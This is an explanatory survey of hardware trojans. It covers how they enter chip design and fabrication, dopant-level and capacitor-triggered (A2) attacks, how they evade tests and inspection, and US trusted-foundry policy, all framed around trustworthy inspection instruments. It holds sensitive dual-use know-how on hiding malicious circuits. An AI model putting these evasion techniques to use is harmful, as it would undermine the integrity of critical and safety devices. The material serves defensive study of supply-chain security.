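# Hardware trojans and trusted fabrication of measurement devices

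## How chips are designed and made, and where a trojan can enter

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a computer chip that alters what the chip does, leaks information from it or makes it fail. In *Hardware Trojans*, a survey of the field's first decade, Xiao, Forte and colleagues (2016) attribute these changes to untrusted third parties. They trace the concern to the cost and complexity of modern electronics, which have brought companies from around the world into the production of a single chip.

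Trojans could affect anyone whose equipment contains chips, but they pose a particular problem for measuring instruments. An outside inspector needs true readings from a radiation monitor at a nuclear site, but the site's operator may have bought, built or installed the monitor. Whether the inspector can rely on it depends first on who handled its chips and what each party could have altered.

### From specification to packaged chip

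A chip, or integrated circuit, is a thin piece of silicon that carries millions or billions of transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the metal wires between them. Engineers write a description of what the circuit should do, software turns the description into a drawing of the transistors and wires, and a factory prints the drawing on silicon. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), a University of Michigan paper on malicious manufacturing, describes the stages of this process and who controls each one.

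The specification for a simple chip in the radiation monitor might require it to count pulses from the detector and set an alarm bit to 1 when the count exceeds a limit. The design house, the company that designs the chip, writes this in a hardware description language such as Verilog or VHDL. The code resembles software but describes a circuit, including which values it stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. Design houses usually license some ready-made blocks, such as a processor core, from other firms. Anyone who contributes code at this stage can add almost any function. The usual verification offers limited protection because engineers mainly test whether the code does what the specification requires, and much less whether it does anything else.

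Synthesis software then converts the code into a netlist, a list of standard cells and the connections between them. A standard cell is a ready-made small circuit, such as an inverter (which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0) or a flip-flop (which stores one bit). The design house runs the software, but another company usually wrote it, and a corrupted tool could insert cells that no engineer asked for. According to *LIB-TRAP* (2026), a study of trojans inside standard cells, outside factories supply their customers with cell libraries as well as manufacturing, so a factory can influence a design before receiving it.

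A back-end team, which may belong to the design house or to a separate firm, decides where each cell sits and how the wires run. Software checks that the result matches the netlist and follows the factory's rules about which shapes it can print. The team then produces a layout file, usually in the GDSII format, which describes each layer of the finished chip as polygons. An attacker in the back-end team knows more about the circuit and can rearrange it more freely than an attacker in the factory, which is why Yang and colleagues treat the factory as the harder place to attack from.

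The design house sends the layout file to a foundry, a factory that manufactures chips from designs supplied by others. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person acting alone, rather than the foundry as a company, could insert a trojan at this stage by intercepting the file, breaking into the foundry's submission portal or working there with access to intermediate files.

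A mask maker uses the layout file to produce masks, the plates through which light prints each layer of the pattern. The foundry then builds up the layers on a wafer, a silicon disc that holds many copies of the chip. Its staff could alter the masks or the chemical recipe. In the model that Yang and colleagues use, however, an attacker at the foundry has only the layout's polygons, must work out from them which wire carries a given signal, such as the alarm bit, and cannot enlarge the chip or move existing parts. The attacker can therefore either change existing circuits or add new ones in the gaps between them. Researchers have demonstrated both, with "dopant" trojans that alter the chemistry of existing transistors and with the A2 trojan, which fits into empty space.

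Other contractors often cut the wafer into chips, seal these in packages and test them on machines that apply stored input patterns and check the outputs. The chips then pass through distributors to whoever assembles the circuit board. *Hardware Trojans I* (2018), a University of New Mexico lecture, lists all of these steps as further insertion points, along with each transfer of parts between companies and the final installation. Someone at this stage can no longer change the chip's design, but can swap the chip or add components beside it. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) rates design and manufacturing as the most plausible entry points for hardware trojans. For changes to a device's built-in software, it rates programming, repair and refurbishment as most plausible, because legitimate reprogramming can mask an illegitimate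 change.

### A small example

Suppose an attacker adds two things to the monitor chip. One is a 48-bit counter that goes up by one at every clock tick. The other is a single XOR gate on the alarm wire. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and here its inputs are the true alarm bit and a wire from the counter, which stays at 0 until the counter reaches a set value:

displayed alarm = true alarm XOR counter wire

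While the counter wire is at 0, the displayed alarm equals the true alarm and the chip behaves exactly as its specification requires. When the wire goes to 1, the gate flips the alarm bit, and dangerous radiation produces no alarm. (Harmless radiation would now produce one, so a careful attacker would choose a gate that holds the bit at 0 instead.)

The counter is the trigger, the part of a trojan that responds to a rare condition and activates the rest. The gate is the payload, the part that does the harm. With a clock of 100 million ticks per second and a set value near the top of its range, the counter needs 2^48 ÷ 10^8 seconds, or about 33 days, to reach that value, so a factory test that lasts seconds will not set it off. If the counter restarts from zero whenever the power goes off, inspectors who switch the instrument on for one afternoon will not set it off either. The attacker has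 to know something about how people will use the device, or build a trigger that counts an unusual event that the attacker can cause at will.

An examiner can look for a trojan before it is triggered, because a dormant counter still draws a little power at every tick. Power use is a side channel, a physical by-product of operation that reveals what a chip is doing. Delay and radio emission are others. To recognise excess power, the examiner must know how much is normal, and this is usually measured on a golden chip, a reference chip known to be free of trojans. Yang and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off for attackers. A more elaborate trigger is less likely to go off during testing, but it takes up more room and disturbs the surrounding circuit more, and conventional counter-based triggers need hundreds of gates.

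### Attacks during design and attacks during fabrication

A design-time attack puts the trojan into the code, a licensed block or the netlist. A fabrication-time attack adds it after the design house has finished the layout file. The same counter and gate could be added in either attack, but an examiner has a trojan-free layout to compare the chip with only if they were added at fabrication time.

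If someone at the foundry added the counter, it is not in the layout file, and a sharp enough image of the silicon will differ from the layout. If an engineer at the design house added it, the counter is in the netlist, the layout file, the masks and every chip, so the silicon matches the layout and an examiner who relied on that match would miss the trojan. Golden chips have the same weakness, because chips made from one set of masks share whatever the masks contain. A reference chip from the production line is therefore of little use until someone has shown by other means that it is clean.

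Each study therefore has to state which parties it assumes are honest, and these assumptions vary. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design is clean when it leaves the design house, so they do not consider dishonest employees, corrupted design software or malicious licensed blocks. Yang and colleagues also trust the back-end team, and a trusted party checks the finished chips using tests unknown to the attacker. *CITADEL* (2026), which uses a language model to write trojans, assumes that the chip designer and the foundry are both honest. Its adversary is the vendor who combines the parts into a larger system and can edit the code but has no access to the layout. Comparing the silicon with the layout file might work well against the attacker in the first two papers but would not detect the trojans in *CITADEL*.

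Any defence against trojans needs some step in the process to be trustworthy. Dorschel and colleagues write that no practical defence is feasible against an essentially unrestricted attacker, so they study one who may only swap a standard cell for another from the same library. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that, for sensors, an independent reference model may expose an unauthorised change to a design, but that no such reference is available when one party controls both the change and the reference. That situation is unusual for a company that sends its own design to a foundry, but it may be normal for an inspector who receives an instrument from the party under inspection.

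### From a physical quantity to a displayed number

The processor in an instrument is only one link in a longer signal chain:

physical quantity → sensor → analog front end → converter → processor → display

In the radiation monitor, a gamma ray strikes the sensor and produces a small pulse of electric charge. The analog front end, a set of amplifiers and filters, enlarges the pulse and removes noise. An analog-to-digital converter turns the height of the pulse into a number. The processor counts these numbers and compares the total with the limit, and the display shows either the count or simply whether the alarm is on. (Wang and colleagues use the word "sensor" more broadly, for everything up to and including the converter.)

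Each link works only on what the previous link delivers, so even a processor that has no trojan and makes no errors will compute a false count from false pulses. The early links are also convenient entry points for an attacker because they are built to respond to the outside world. Wang and colleagues built trojans into sensor circuits from small parts such as resistors, diodes and simple gates. They designed the trojans to respond to physical signals directed at the sensor, such as ultrasound, laser light or radio interference, so triggering them required no digital command to the instrument. They add that cost often limits manufacturers' final tests of sensors to basic function, so a buyer cannot assume that the factory checked for trojans.

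### Why designers gave up their factories, and the 2005 report

Chip companies once did nearly everything themselves, from product definition to final testing. *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, explains how this ended. Each new process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named by a length such as 65 nanometres, needed more expensive equipment, and by 2005 a full-scale 65 nm factory cost close to $3 billion. Foundries that accept work from all qualified customers arose in the 1990s and spread that cost over many designs. Companies without factories, called "fabless" companies, had better financial results, which pressured the older firms to follow. At the time of the report, fabless companies accounted for 16% of the US chip industry. Two decades later, Dorschel and colleagues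 wrote that most design houses no longer own or operate an advanced factory.

The defence department had little power to resist because its share of the chip market had fallen from 7% in the 1970s to 1 or 2%. The Board expected that by the end of 2005 there would be 59 factories worldwide for 300 mm wafers, the newest kind, with 16 of them in the United States. It thought at most three of those could make trusted chips for the department.

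The Board worried that "Trojan horses" might end up in chips for military systems and go undetected. It wrote that "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication" and held that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably detect an alteration. Its support for so strong a claim was rather thin. It cited a briefing by Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, an industry research consortium. In a slide, Goodall compared exhaustive signal testing to the travelling-salesman problem, for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows, and noted that any imaging from outside would have to resolve nanometre features through the package. These arguments are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they are not results from trials on altered chips.

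The report also included a draft purchasing rule that would have required custom chips to come from a certified foundry in the United States. The draft exempted custom analog devices with no digital logic. This may have been a sensible way to save money on most military electronics, but in a measuring instrument it would have exempted the amplifier that first handles the sensor's signal.

US policy on the matter began before the Board's report. The Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014) traces it to a memorandum of October 2003 and a pilot programme of 2004, which grew into the accreditation of suppliers for every step from design to testing. The report's influence on research is clearer. It called for work on "design for trust evaluation", modelled on existing methods of designing chips to be easy to test, and for a yearly competition to try out defences. One Board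 member, Thomas Hartwick, opposed the proposals to give financial support to a profitable industry, though he agreed that chip security was a pressing need. In late 2007 the Pentagon issued contracts for Trust in Integrated Circuits, a three-year programme of its research agency DARPA. The trade publication Defense Industry Daily presents the programme as a response to the Board's warning. Expectations were high. Newswise's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, a summary of an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, described a possible "guaranteed method" of telling whether a chip was compromised.

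A defence department that orders a custom chip starts from a design it commissioned, but an inspector may have no such design and may need to rely on a device made by a party with reason to cheat. One approach is to vet the companies and people at each step and accept the chip because of where it came from. Another, known as quantifiable assurance, is to buy from ordinary commercial makers and use measurements and process records to estimate the risk of tampering. A third is to leave the chip untrusted and check its work with a smaller device or calculation that the user does trust. The two parties can also build an instrument simple enough for each of them to examine.

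## What a hostile foundry can build into a chip

The threat each of these approaches has to guard against depends on what an attacker at a foundry can do with a finished layout file. According to *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019), the hardest part of adding a trojan at this stage is finding empty space for it and wiring it to a signal that matters. But dopant trojans need no extra space or wires, and A2's trigger is only about the size of a standard cell.

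### Changing the doping of a transistor

Pure silicon conducts electricity poorly, so foundries dope it, which means adding traces of other elements in chosen places. N-type doping supplies extra electrons, and p-type doping leaves gaps that can also carry current. A transistor has two regions of one type, the source and the drain, inside a larger region of the other type, the well. The boundary between the types blocks current until a voltage on the transistor's control terminal opens a path.

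*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that swapping the doping types in a few places can permanently fix a logic gate's output. Its simplest example is an inverter, which contains two transistors. The upper one connects the output to the supply voltage (a 1) when the input is 0, and the lower one connects it to ground (a 0) when the input is 1. In the upper transistor, the source and drain are p-type and sit in an n-type well, which has its own connection to the supply. If the foundry makes them n-type too, no boundary separates them from the well, and the output has a permanent path to the supply. A similar swap in the lower transistor cuts the output off from ground. The inverter then outputs 1 whatever its input.

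The altered inverter has the same transistors and wires, in the same places. An examiner who photographs a chip's layers and compares them with the layout file can usually find an extra wire or transistor, but ordinary images do not reliably show doping. A foundry is also able to make this change. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in the extended version of *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, point out that a very similar technique is already sold to stop competitors from copying chips.

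An earlier proposal had used doping to make chips wear out sooner, but an attacker could not predict when a given chip would fail. Fixing the output of a gate is more precise, but the change is active from the moment the chip leaves the factory, so testing may reveal it. If a foundry fixed the alarm bit of the radiation monitor at 0, a technician who held a radioactive source next to the monitor would discover the fault immediately. A doping trojan without a trigger therefore needs a target whose wrong outputs look correct, or a payload that does not change the outputs. Becker and colleagues built one example of each.

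### A random number generator with too little randomness

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so many processors contain a random number generator. Becker and colleagues based their target on the generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, partly because detailed information about its design and testing was public. A physical noise source supplies random bits, and a digital stage uses them to fill two 128-bit registers, K and c. It then produces each output by encrypting c with the key K, using a standard cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES):

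output = AES_K(c)

Someone trying to guess an output of the original generator faces 2^128 possibilities. The trojan alters the flip-flops in the two registers so that all 128 bits of K and all but n bits of c become constants the attacker chooses. Each output then depends on only n random bits, so n = 32 leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities. A computer that checked a million possibilities per second would check them all in about 72 minutes, compared with roughly 10^25 years for the original generator.

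The physical change affects only four of the 32 transistors in each of 224 flip-flops, or 896 in total. The other transistors in those flip-flops keep switching, so power use falls only a little.

Statistical tests do not reveal the loss because AES turns inputs that differ in a few bits into outputs with no visible relation. The tests therefore find no patterns in the output, even though it draws on a tiny fraction of the numbers it should. With n = 32, the altered generator passed every test in a suite from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A larger n would make the trojan harder to find but the attacker's search longer.

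The generator also tests itself each time it powers up. It disconnects the noise source, feeds in a fixed sequence of bits and compresses four outputs, 512 bits in all, into a 32-bit checksum. The digital stage passes if the checksum matches a stored value. Fixing the registers changes the outputs and so would normally change the checksum. But each choice of constants has a 1 in 2^32 chance of producing the expected checksum, and the attacker can simulate different constants until one set works. Becker and colleagues estimate that this takes 2^31 tries on average, or about two billion. If the tries are independent, the average is twice that, which is still feasible on a computer. An attacker could instead disable the error signal, but a self-test that never reported a manufacturing defect might arouse suspicion.

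Chips often have test ports that let outside equipment read their internal state. Intel left these out of the generator because they could help someone extract secrets, so the self-test was the only functional test that a trojan in the circuit would have to pass.

The self-test is vulnerable because its test sequence is fixed, so an attacker can work out in advance the output the chip must produce. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) proposes keeping the sequence unknown until manufacture is over. In one version, the buyer or a trusted third party programs a key into the finished chip, and the key determines the sequence and the expected checksum. In the other, a remote system supplies different test patterns each time. A foundry that had already fixed its constants would then pass the test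 only by luck. Both versions assume that the foundry has not altered the self-test circuit, but Becker and colleagues note that an attacker could put a trojan there too.

### A circuit that computes correctly and leaks its key

The team's other target was an S-box, the part of AES that replaces each byte with another according to a fixed table. An ordinary S-box draws slightly different amounts of power for different data, so an attacker who measures this many times can often work out the secret key. Becker and colleagues therefore started with a design that resists this attack. It computes every signal together with its opposite, so the number of 1s stays constant, and resets its logic to 0 between calculations. A random "mask" bit decides which wire of each pair carries the true value.

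The trojan changes the doping in two small gates that belong to one larger gate. When the larger gate's two inputs are a = 1 and b = 0, current can flow straight from the supply to ground. The attacker weakens the transistors on the supply side so that the output voltage stays close to its correct value. The logic is unchanged, so a test that compares outputs with their expected values does not detect the trojan.

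The difference appears in the power use. According to figures that Becker and colleagues presented with the original paper, the altered gate uses about 120 femtojoules for this combination, whereas the unaltered gate uses about 67. For every other combination, the altered gate uses slightly less than the unaltered one. The mask bit makes almost no difference to the power use, so it no longer hides whether this combination occurred. Someone who knows which gate is altered can predict its power use for each possible key and see which prediction fits. In simulation, the correlation for the correct key reached 0.997.

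An evaluator who did not know about the trojan would probably not find it with common power attacks. Becker and colleagues tried several on the chip design with and without the trojan. The original design already had a small weakness against one of them, and the trojan did not make it worse. They chose the trojan's location partly for this reason, and they acknowledge that other attacks might expose it. They argue that an attacker who knows the evaluation methods, for instance because a standard lists them, can design a trojan to evade them.

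For both case studies, Becker and colleagues drew the layouts and simulated them, but did not manufacture a chip. The simulations left out measurement noise and the activity of the rest of the chip, so a real power attack would be harder than the 0.997 suggests. Both case studies also depended on information that a foundry may not have. The team thinks the main practical obstacles are probably reverse-engineering the design and learning how the buyer will test it.

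### A trigger made from a capacitor

An attacker who does not know the tests needs a trigger that almost no test will set off. The 48-bit counter in the earlier example is one such trigger, but counters like it are large. In A2, Yang and colleagues replaced the counter with a capacitor, which stores electric charge.

The trigger monitors one wire in the processor. Each time the wire switches from 0 to 1, a little charge enters the capacitor and raises its voltage. When the voltage passes a threshold, the payload activates. The capacitor also constantly leaks charge, so if the wire stops switching, the voltage falls and the trigger resets without extra circuitry.

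The design uses a small capacitor, C_unit, to deliver charge in measured portions to a larger one, C_main. While the wire is at 0, C_unit fills to the supply voltage, VDD. When the wire switches to 1, the trigger connects the two capacitors, and charge flows between them until their voltages are equal. If C_main was at voltage V0 beforehand, the total charge is C_unit × VDD + C_main × V0. Dividing this by the combined capacitance gives the new voltage, and subtracting V0 gives the size of the step:

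ΔV = C_unit(VDD − V0) / (C_unit + C_main)

The steps get smaller as C_main charges, because the difference between VDD and V0 shrinks. If C_unit is one tenth of the total capacitance and nothing leaks, the first switch raises C_main from zero to 10% of the supply voltage. The second adds a tenth of the remaining 90%, which brings it to 19%, and the next four bring it to 27, 34, 41 and 47%. After k switches, the voltage is 1 − 0.9^k of the supply voltage. With a threshold at half the supply voltage, the trigger would fire on the seventh switch, when C_main reaches about 52%.

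Leakage makes A2's trigger respond only to rapid bursts of switching. Suppose now that C_main loses 6% of the supply voltage between one switch and the next. The voltage then settles into a cycle, rising from 40% to 46% at each switch and falling back to 40% before the next. It never reaches 50%, however long the wire keeps switching at that rate. If the wire switches faster, less charge leaks away between switches and the trigger can fire. An ordinary counter would eventually reach its set value even if the event happened only once a day.

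Yang and colleagues connected the trigger to the privilege bit of a processor. Operating systems run ordinary programs in a restricted "user mode" and keep full control of the machine for themselves in "supervisor mode". The processor stores the current mode in a single flip-flop, and the A2 payload is one added gate that forces this flip-flop to 1. The trigger's input is a wire that signals when a program has tried to divide by zero. Normal software rarely does this, but an attacker with no special privileges can write a program that does it repeatedly to gain full control.

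Another version of the trojan has two triggers that must both fire. It responds to a program that alternates quickly between signed and unsigned division, a pattern that normal programming tools are unlikely to produce. For convenience, this version changes an unused bit in the same register instead of the privilege bit.

### Results from the A2 chip

Yang and colleagues had the chip made because no available software could simulate a whole processor and the trigger's analog behaviour together for long enough. They used a 65 nm process and the OR1200, an open-source processor simpler than those in personal computers. Both versions of the attack overwrote their target bits in all ten chips tested, at each of six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C.

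The one-stage version used ordinary transistors for its capacitor. The two-stage version used transistors with a thicker insulating layer, which leak less but take up more room. The team could measure each trigger directly using separate copies elsewhere on the chip.

| | Ordinary transistors | Thick-insulation transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | One-stage | Two-stage |
| Switches needed at 120 MHz, measured average | 7.4 | 12.6 |
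| Switches needed at 120 MHz, simulated | 7 | 14 |
| Time before the trigger resets, measured | about 1 µs | about 5 µs |
| Power during an attack, simulated | 0.5 µW | 5.3 nW |

The simulations predicted the number of switches well, which matters because few attackers could afford to make trial chips. They were less accurate on the reset time of the thick-insulation trigger, which they had predicted to be 25 µs. In the measurements, two of the ten chips could not fire the ordinary trigger when the wire switched at only 10.9 MHz. Heat increases leakage, so a warm chip generally needs faster switching. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this to build a trojan that works only in the cold.

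The team tested for accidental firing by running five programs from MiBench, a collection of 31 typical programs for small processors, at all six temperatures. Neither version fired. The five programs came from different categories, so they exercised different parts of the processor, but they are a small sample of what a processor might run. An accidental firing might also go unnoticed, because most software behaves the same in either mode.

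Yang and colleagues write that the trigger of their trojan, A2, takes up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. Their image of the chip shows a trigger of 6.4 by 2 µm on a chip of 2.1 mm², which is about 0.0006%. They also write that an early method of detecting trojans by their power use works only if the trojan makes up at least 0.01% of the circuit, and that A2 is ten times smaller than that. The 0.08% bound is too loose to support this claim, but the dimensions in the image do support it.

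For comparison, they designed a digital trojan that does the same job. It needed 91 standard cells and 382 µm². They describe this as almost two orders of magnitude more than A2. That fits the number of cells better than the area, which is about 30 times that of the trigger they show.

The trigger also uses very little power compared with the chip, which drew 6.2 mW on standby and between 16.6 and 23.7 mW while running the five ordinary programs. Even the ordinary trigger, at 0.5 µW, would add less than one part in 12,000 to the standby figure. The power readings varied by up to 3 µW in either direction, six times what that trigger would add. The thick-insulation trigger's 5.3 nW is about a millionth of the standby power. These estimates assume that the watched wire switches as fast as the attack program can drive it, and the trigger would draw less during normal use. The attack programs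 drew 19.5 and 22.6 mW, within the range of the ordinary programs.

A trojan can also be detected if it slows the signals it touches. In simulation, A2 added an average of 1.2 picoseconds to the delay of the watched wire. (The delays printed in the paper imply about 1.1.) The paper says this is 0.33% of the processor's 4-nanosecond clock period, but it is 0.03%. The error does not weaken the paper's argument, because a smaller delay makes the attack harder to detect.

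### Hiding from inspection or from tests

Yang and colleagues see the two attacks as different trade-offs between hiding from inspection and hiding from testing. Doping changes are very hard to find by looking at the chip, but the attacker can only use existing circuits, which leaves little room for an elaborate trigger and makes the trojan easier to expose by testing. A2 adds a cell and several connections that a microscope could in principle show, but it stays dormant until the attacker activates it. Yang and colleagues think A2's trade-off is a good one for an attacker, since buyers test every chip but can rarely afford to strip one down layer by layer and photograph it.

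The trojans in the random number generator and the S-box are partial exceptions. Neither has a trigger, yet the generator passed its functional tests, and the S-box trojan was built so that such tests have nothing to detect. This was possible because of the circuits chosen as targets, and it is unclear how many others would work. Neither a processor's privilege bit nor the radiation monitor's alarm bit would. If the privilege bit were permanently 1, software would soon behave strangely when someone tested for it.

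Becker and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the self-test and the evaluators' methods, while Yang and colleagues assumed one who knows nothing about the tests that will follow manufacture. Secret or changing tests are therefore a good defence for the random number generator, but they do much less against A2, which is triggered by a burst of events that a tester would have to produce by chance.

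Some designs fall between these extremes. Yang and colleagues describe "parametric" trojans, which use doping changes but take effect only when the supply voltage dips. An attacker with access to the device's power supply therefore has some control over when the trojan acts, without having to add a circuit. Needing that access is a serious restriction for attacks on most computers, but it would be less of one at an inspected site whose operator provides the electricity for the inspector's instruments.

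Researchers disagree about how visible each attack is. Yang and colleagues cite later work which found that doping changes show up if the examiner removes more layers and images the contacts beneath the wiring, at an estimated 16 times the cost of stopping at the metal. Dorschel and colleagues still expected in 2026 that imaging the doping of a whole chip would be costly and difficult. Becker and colleagues wrote that an examiner could easily detect added gates, but Yang and colleagues believe that even an electron microscope would not help much because their gate looks almost the same as all the others. Detection also depends heavily on what the examiner can compare the image with. A cell that looks normal is still suspicious if a trustworthy layout file shows only filler in that position.

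Because A2 needs a gap in the layout, designers could try to leave none. But cells normally cover only about 60 to 70% of a digital chip, since the wires need room, and Yang and colleagues easily found space on a chip that was 80% full. One existing defence fills the gaps with working logic whose removal a test would reveal. Yang and colleagues argue that this logic would have to fill every gap, contain nothing redundant and be fully covered by tests, because an attacker could replace any untested part. It would also take up space that the wires need, and could make the chip slower or impossible to route. *T-TER* (2019), which proposes tamper-evident wiring as a defence against A2, treats the A2 trigger as ideal for an attacker because it is small, stealthy and easy to control.

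Split manufacturing is another possible defense, which divides production so that no single foundry sees the whole design. An untrusted foundry makes the transistors and some of the wires, and a trusted one adds the rest. Yang and colleagues doubt that the usual version would stop A2, because the untrusted foundry still makes the flip-flop under attack, and earlier researchers had reconstructed up to 96% of the missing wires from knowledge of how design software arranges a chip. They think moving all the wiring to the trusted foundry might work, but it would require a vast number of very fine connections between the two parts, and nobody had yet made a chip that way.

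### What the A2 experiment left open

The paper describes an attack by a foundry, but the attackers in its experiment had more information than a foundry would have. Yang and colleagues produced the layout themselves, so they already knew which wire signalled a division by zero and which flip-flop held the privilege bit. They "expect" that a foundry could find both by converting the layout back into a netlist and simulating it. They identified the flip-flop in a netlist without meaningful names, which supports their expectation, but they did not perform the whole attack from the layout file alone.

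Later work has made the physical side of such an attack more credible. Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, added trojans to four encryption circuits on a 65 nm chip, using a standard procedure for making late changes to a design. They report that this takes a little over an hour and that the trojans worked in every sample they tested. These trojans leak keys through power use, as in the S-box study, so the experiment is evidence about how quickly someone can modify a finished layout, not about A2's trigger.

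The team also did not directly test their claim that A2 evades existing defences. They simulated the trigger's power use because their equipment could not measure it, then argued from the trigger's size and behaviour that each known method would fail. They did not apply any of those methods themselves or give the chips to an independent group. Their argument about power is persuasive because the trigger's power use is far below the chip's normal fluctuations. Their argument that visual inspection would fail is weaker. The defence they prefer is to have trusted circuits monitor the processor as it runs.

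It is also unclear how far the result extends to other chips. The authors expect an attack on a modern personal-computer processor to be easier to carry out and harder to detect, because it contains many more suitable wires. However, they note that such processors have several copies of many units, so a trigger attached to one copy might miss some of the events. The 65 nm process was a difficult case for them because its transistors leak more than either older or newer types. Based on simulations, they suggest that a low-power version of the same process would make the attack easier, but they did not make the chips.

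For measuring instruments, the most important assumption is that the attacker can run a program on the processor. This is realistic for a shared computer, but many instruments run only the software their makers installed, and an inspector would probably not let the host add any. An attacker would then need a trigger that responds to whatever the instrument measures. Yang and colleagues give the example of a radar whose chip reacts to a particular type of aircraft. They expect that A2 could be adapted to this case, but did not try it. The measurements would have to make some normally quiet wire switch fast enough to overcome the leakage, and an attacker has less influence over incoming measurements than over a program.

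Other researchers have since relaxed some of these constraints. *SPICED* (2024), a study of how to detect trojans in analog circuits, describes a variant of A2 called DELTA, whose trigger an attacker can attach to any wire, including one that switches often. It also reports that A2-type trojans can distort the output voltage of an analog circuit, so in an instrument they could target the amplifier rather than the processor. Wang and colleagues' sensor trojans also rely on a slowly charging capacitor, but they use much larger components that take about four seconds to charge, long enough to escape a brief factory test.

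## How the US defence department decides which chips to trust

Stripping a chip down to look for something as small as an A2 trigger is too expensive for routine purchases, so the US defence department has mostly tried to control who makes its chips. It began approving companies in advance in 2004 and later required its programmes to buy custom chips from them. Around 2020, some of its officials argued that this had cut the department off from the best factories. They proposed buying chips commercially and relying on quantifiable assurance instead. The department's current rules combine the two approaches, but it is not obvious that either would stop a competent attacker.

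### Approving the maker

The Trusted Foundry programme started as a joint effort of the defence department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US codes and signals intelligence. *Trusted Foundry Program*, an archived government web page, gives the programme's purpose as access to advanced chips from secure sources within the United States. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, which accredits the suppliers, defines "trusted" on its *Trusted Supplier Program* page as confidence gained by assessing "the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. An approved source is supposed to record who has held the chips, prevent tampering, keep outsiders from studying the design and maintain supply.

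Accreditation covers design, mask making, foundry work, packaging and testing. It also covers aggregators, which combine several customers' designs on one wafer, and brokers, which can arrange the whole process for a customer. If the radiation monitor's chip were made entirely through accredited suppliers, an approved company would handle each step and document each transfer to the next.

*Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2024), a conference talk by a contractor who does outreach for the programme, lists what accreditation involves. The supplier needs buildings and staff with security clearance, systems for controlling quality and design changes, a chain-of-custody plan, process controls, and internal and external audits. The agency reviews each accreditation every year.

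Companies advertise a grade called Category 1A. *Zephyr Photonics Certified as DoD Supplier*, a trade report on one company's announcement, calls it the highest designation the department awards. Each accreditation covers a particular service at a particular site. Global Military Communications' *US Department of Defense expands Mercury Systems Trusted Supplier accreditation* (2017) reports that Mercury Systems, which already held Category 1A for brokering, packaging, assembly and testing in Phoenix, Arizona, obtained it separately for design in Chelmsford, Massachusetts. A buyer could not use the Phoenix accreditation as evidence about a chip's design or masks.

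Instruction 5200.44 requires accredited suppliers for chips that are designed, made or tailored for a military use and go into important systems. These include national security systems and any others that officials consider critical to military or intelligence missions. An earlier text of the instruction, the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions* (2018), included no exception to this rule. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), keeps the rule but lets the head of the military service or agency concerned approve another supplier if no accredited one is available. The head must first consider factors such as vulnerabilities, testing and intelligence about the supplier.

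In an earlier talk with the same title, Chesebrough (2023) counted 83 accredited suppliers on 6 September 2023, up from 49 on the archived page. Together they offered 193 accredited services. The breakdown lists 51 companies, 16 foundries, 4 government organisations and 3 universities, or 74 in total. The 83 are supplier codes, so some organisations may be included more than once.

GlobalFoundries, which has factories in New York and Vermont, holds the main manufacturing contract. The Defense Microelectronics Activity values it at $3.13 billion, with fixed prices and a ten-year ordering period. The contract leaves the quantity open, so the figure is better read as a limit on future orders than as money already spent. According to Chesebrough, the arrangement pools orders from across the government to set prices and guarantees access for projects of any size. This is valuable to a customer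 that needs small numbers of chips for decades, long after a commercial maker would have stopped producing them.

The security argument for approving the maker starts from the difficulty of finding a trojan in a finished chip. If tests and images often miss trojans, keeping attackers away from the design may do more good than inspecting the product. Secrecy also helps, because an attacker usually needs to know something about the design or its tests, and clearances and controlled files reduce the number of people who can learn it. Accreditation also works in old factories with little automation, which produce few electronic records to analyse.

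### Buying commercially and measuring the risk

In May 2020 the department's director of research and engineering for modernisation told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed and that the department would adopt a "zero trust" approach, which assumes that nothing it buys is safe until someone has validated it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) records the reasons officials gave. They thought a leading factory could not meet the accreditation rules and still compete, because it has to recruit its specialised engineers worldwide. Commercial pressure was leaving the accredited foundries with increasingly obsolete technology. The rules also did not allow for the many designs whose secret part a customer can now load into the chip after manufacture, so that the foundry never sees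 it.

The officials who made these arguments wanted a change, but an outside review later supported much of what they said. In 2022 a congressional committee asked the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, to examine quantifiable assurance. She assembled a panel of 27 experts from government, industry and universities. Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, reports that GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process gained accreditation only in March 2023, and that the department had no plan to accredit anything more advanced. She illustrates the economics with IBM, which in 2014 paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take its chip business.

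The DoD Office of Inspector General describes quantifiable assurance as having three steps. The programme buying the chip first analyses the possible attacks and the countermeasures against each. It then writes a plan listing the countermeasures it will use and justifying the remaining risks. Finally, specialists check that the analysis and plan are complete and correct. The intended reviewer was the Joint Federated Assurance Center, a network of defence laboratories that advises programmes on hardware and software security.

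Much of the evidence comes from records that chip makers already keep to control quality. Coleman lists several questions that the records could answer:

- Did a batch of wafers spend longer than expected at some step, which might have given someone time to tamper with it?
- Did the foundry process this customer's batch differently from others?
- Did it make more chips than the customer ordered?
- Did the layout team use methods of placing and wiring cells that prevent or reveal added circuits?

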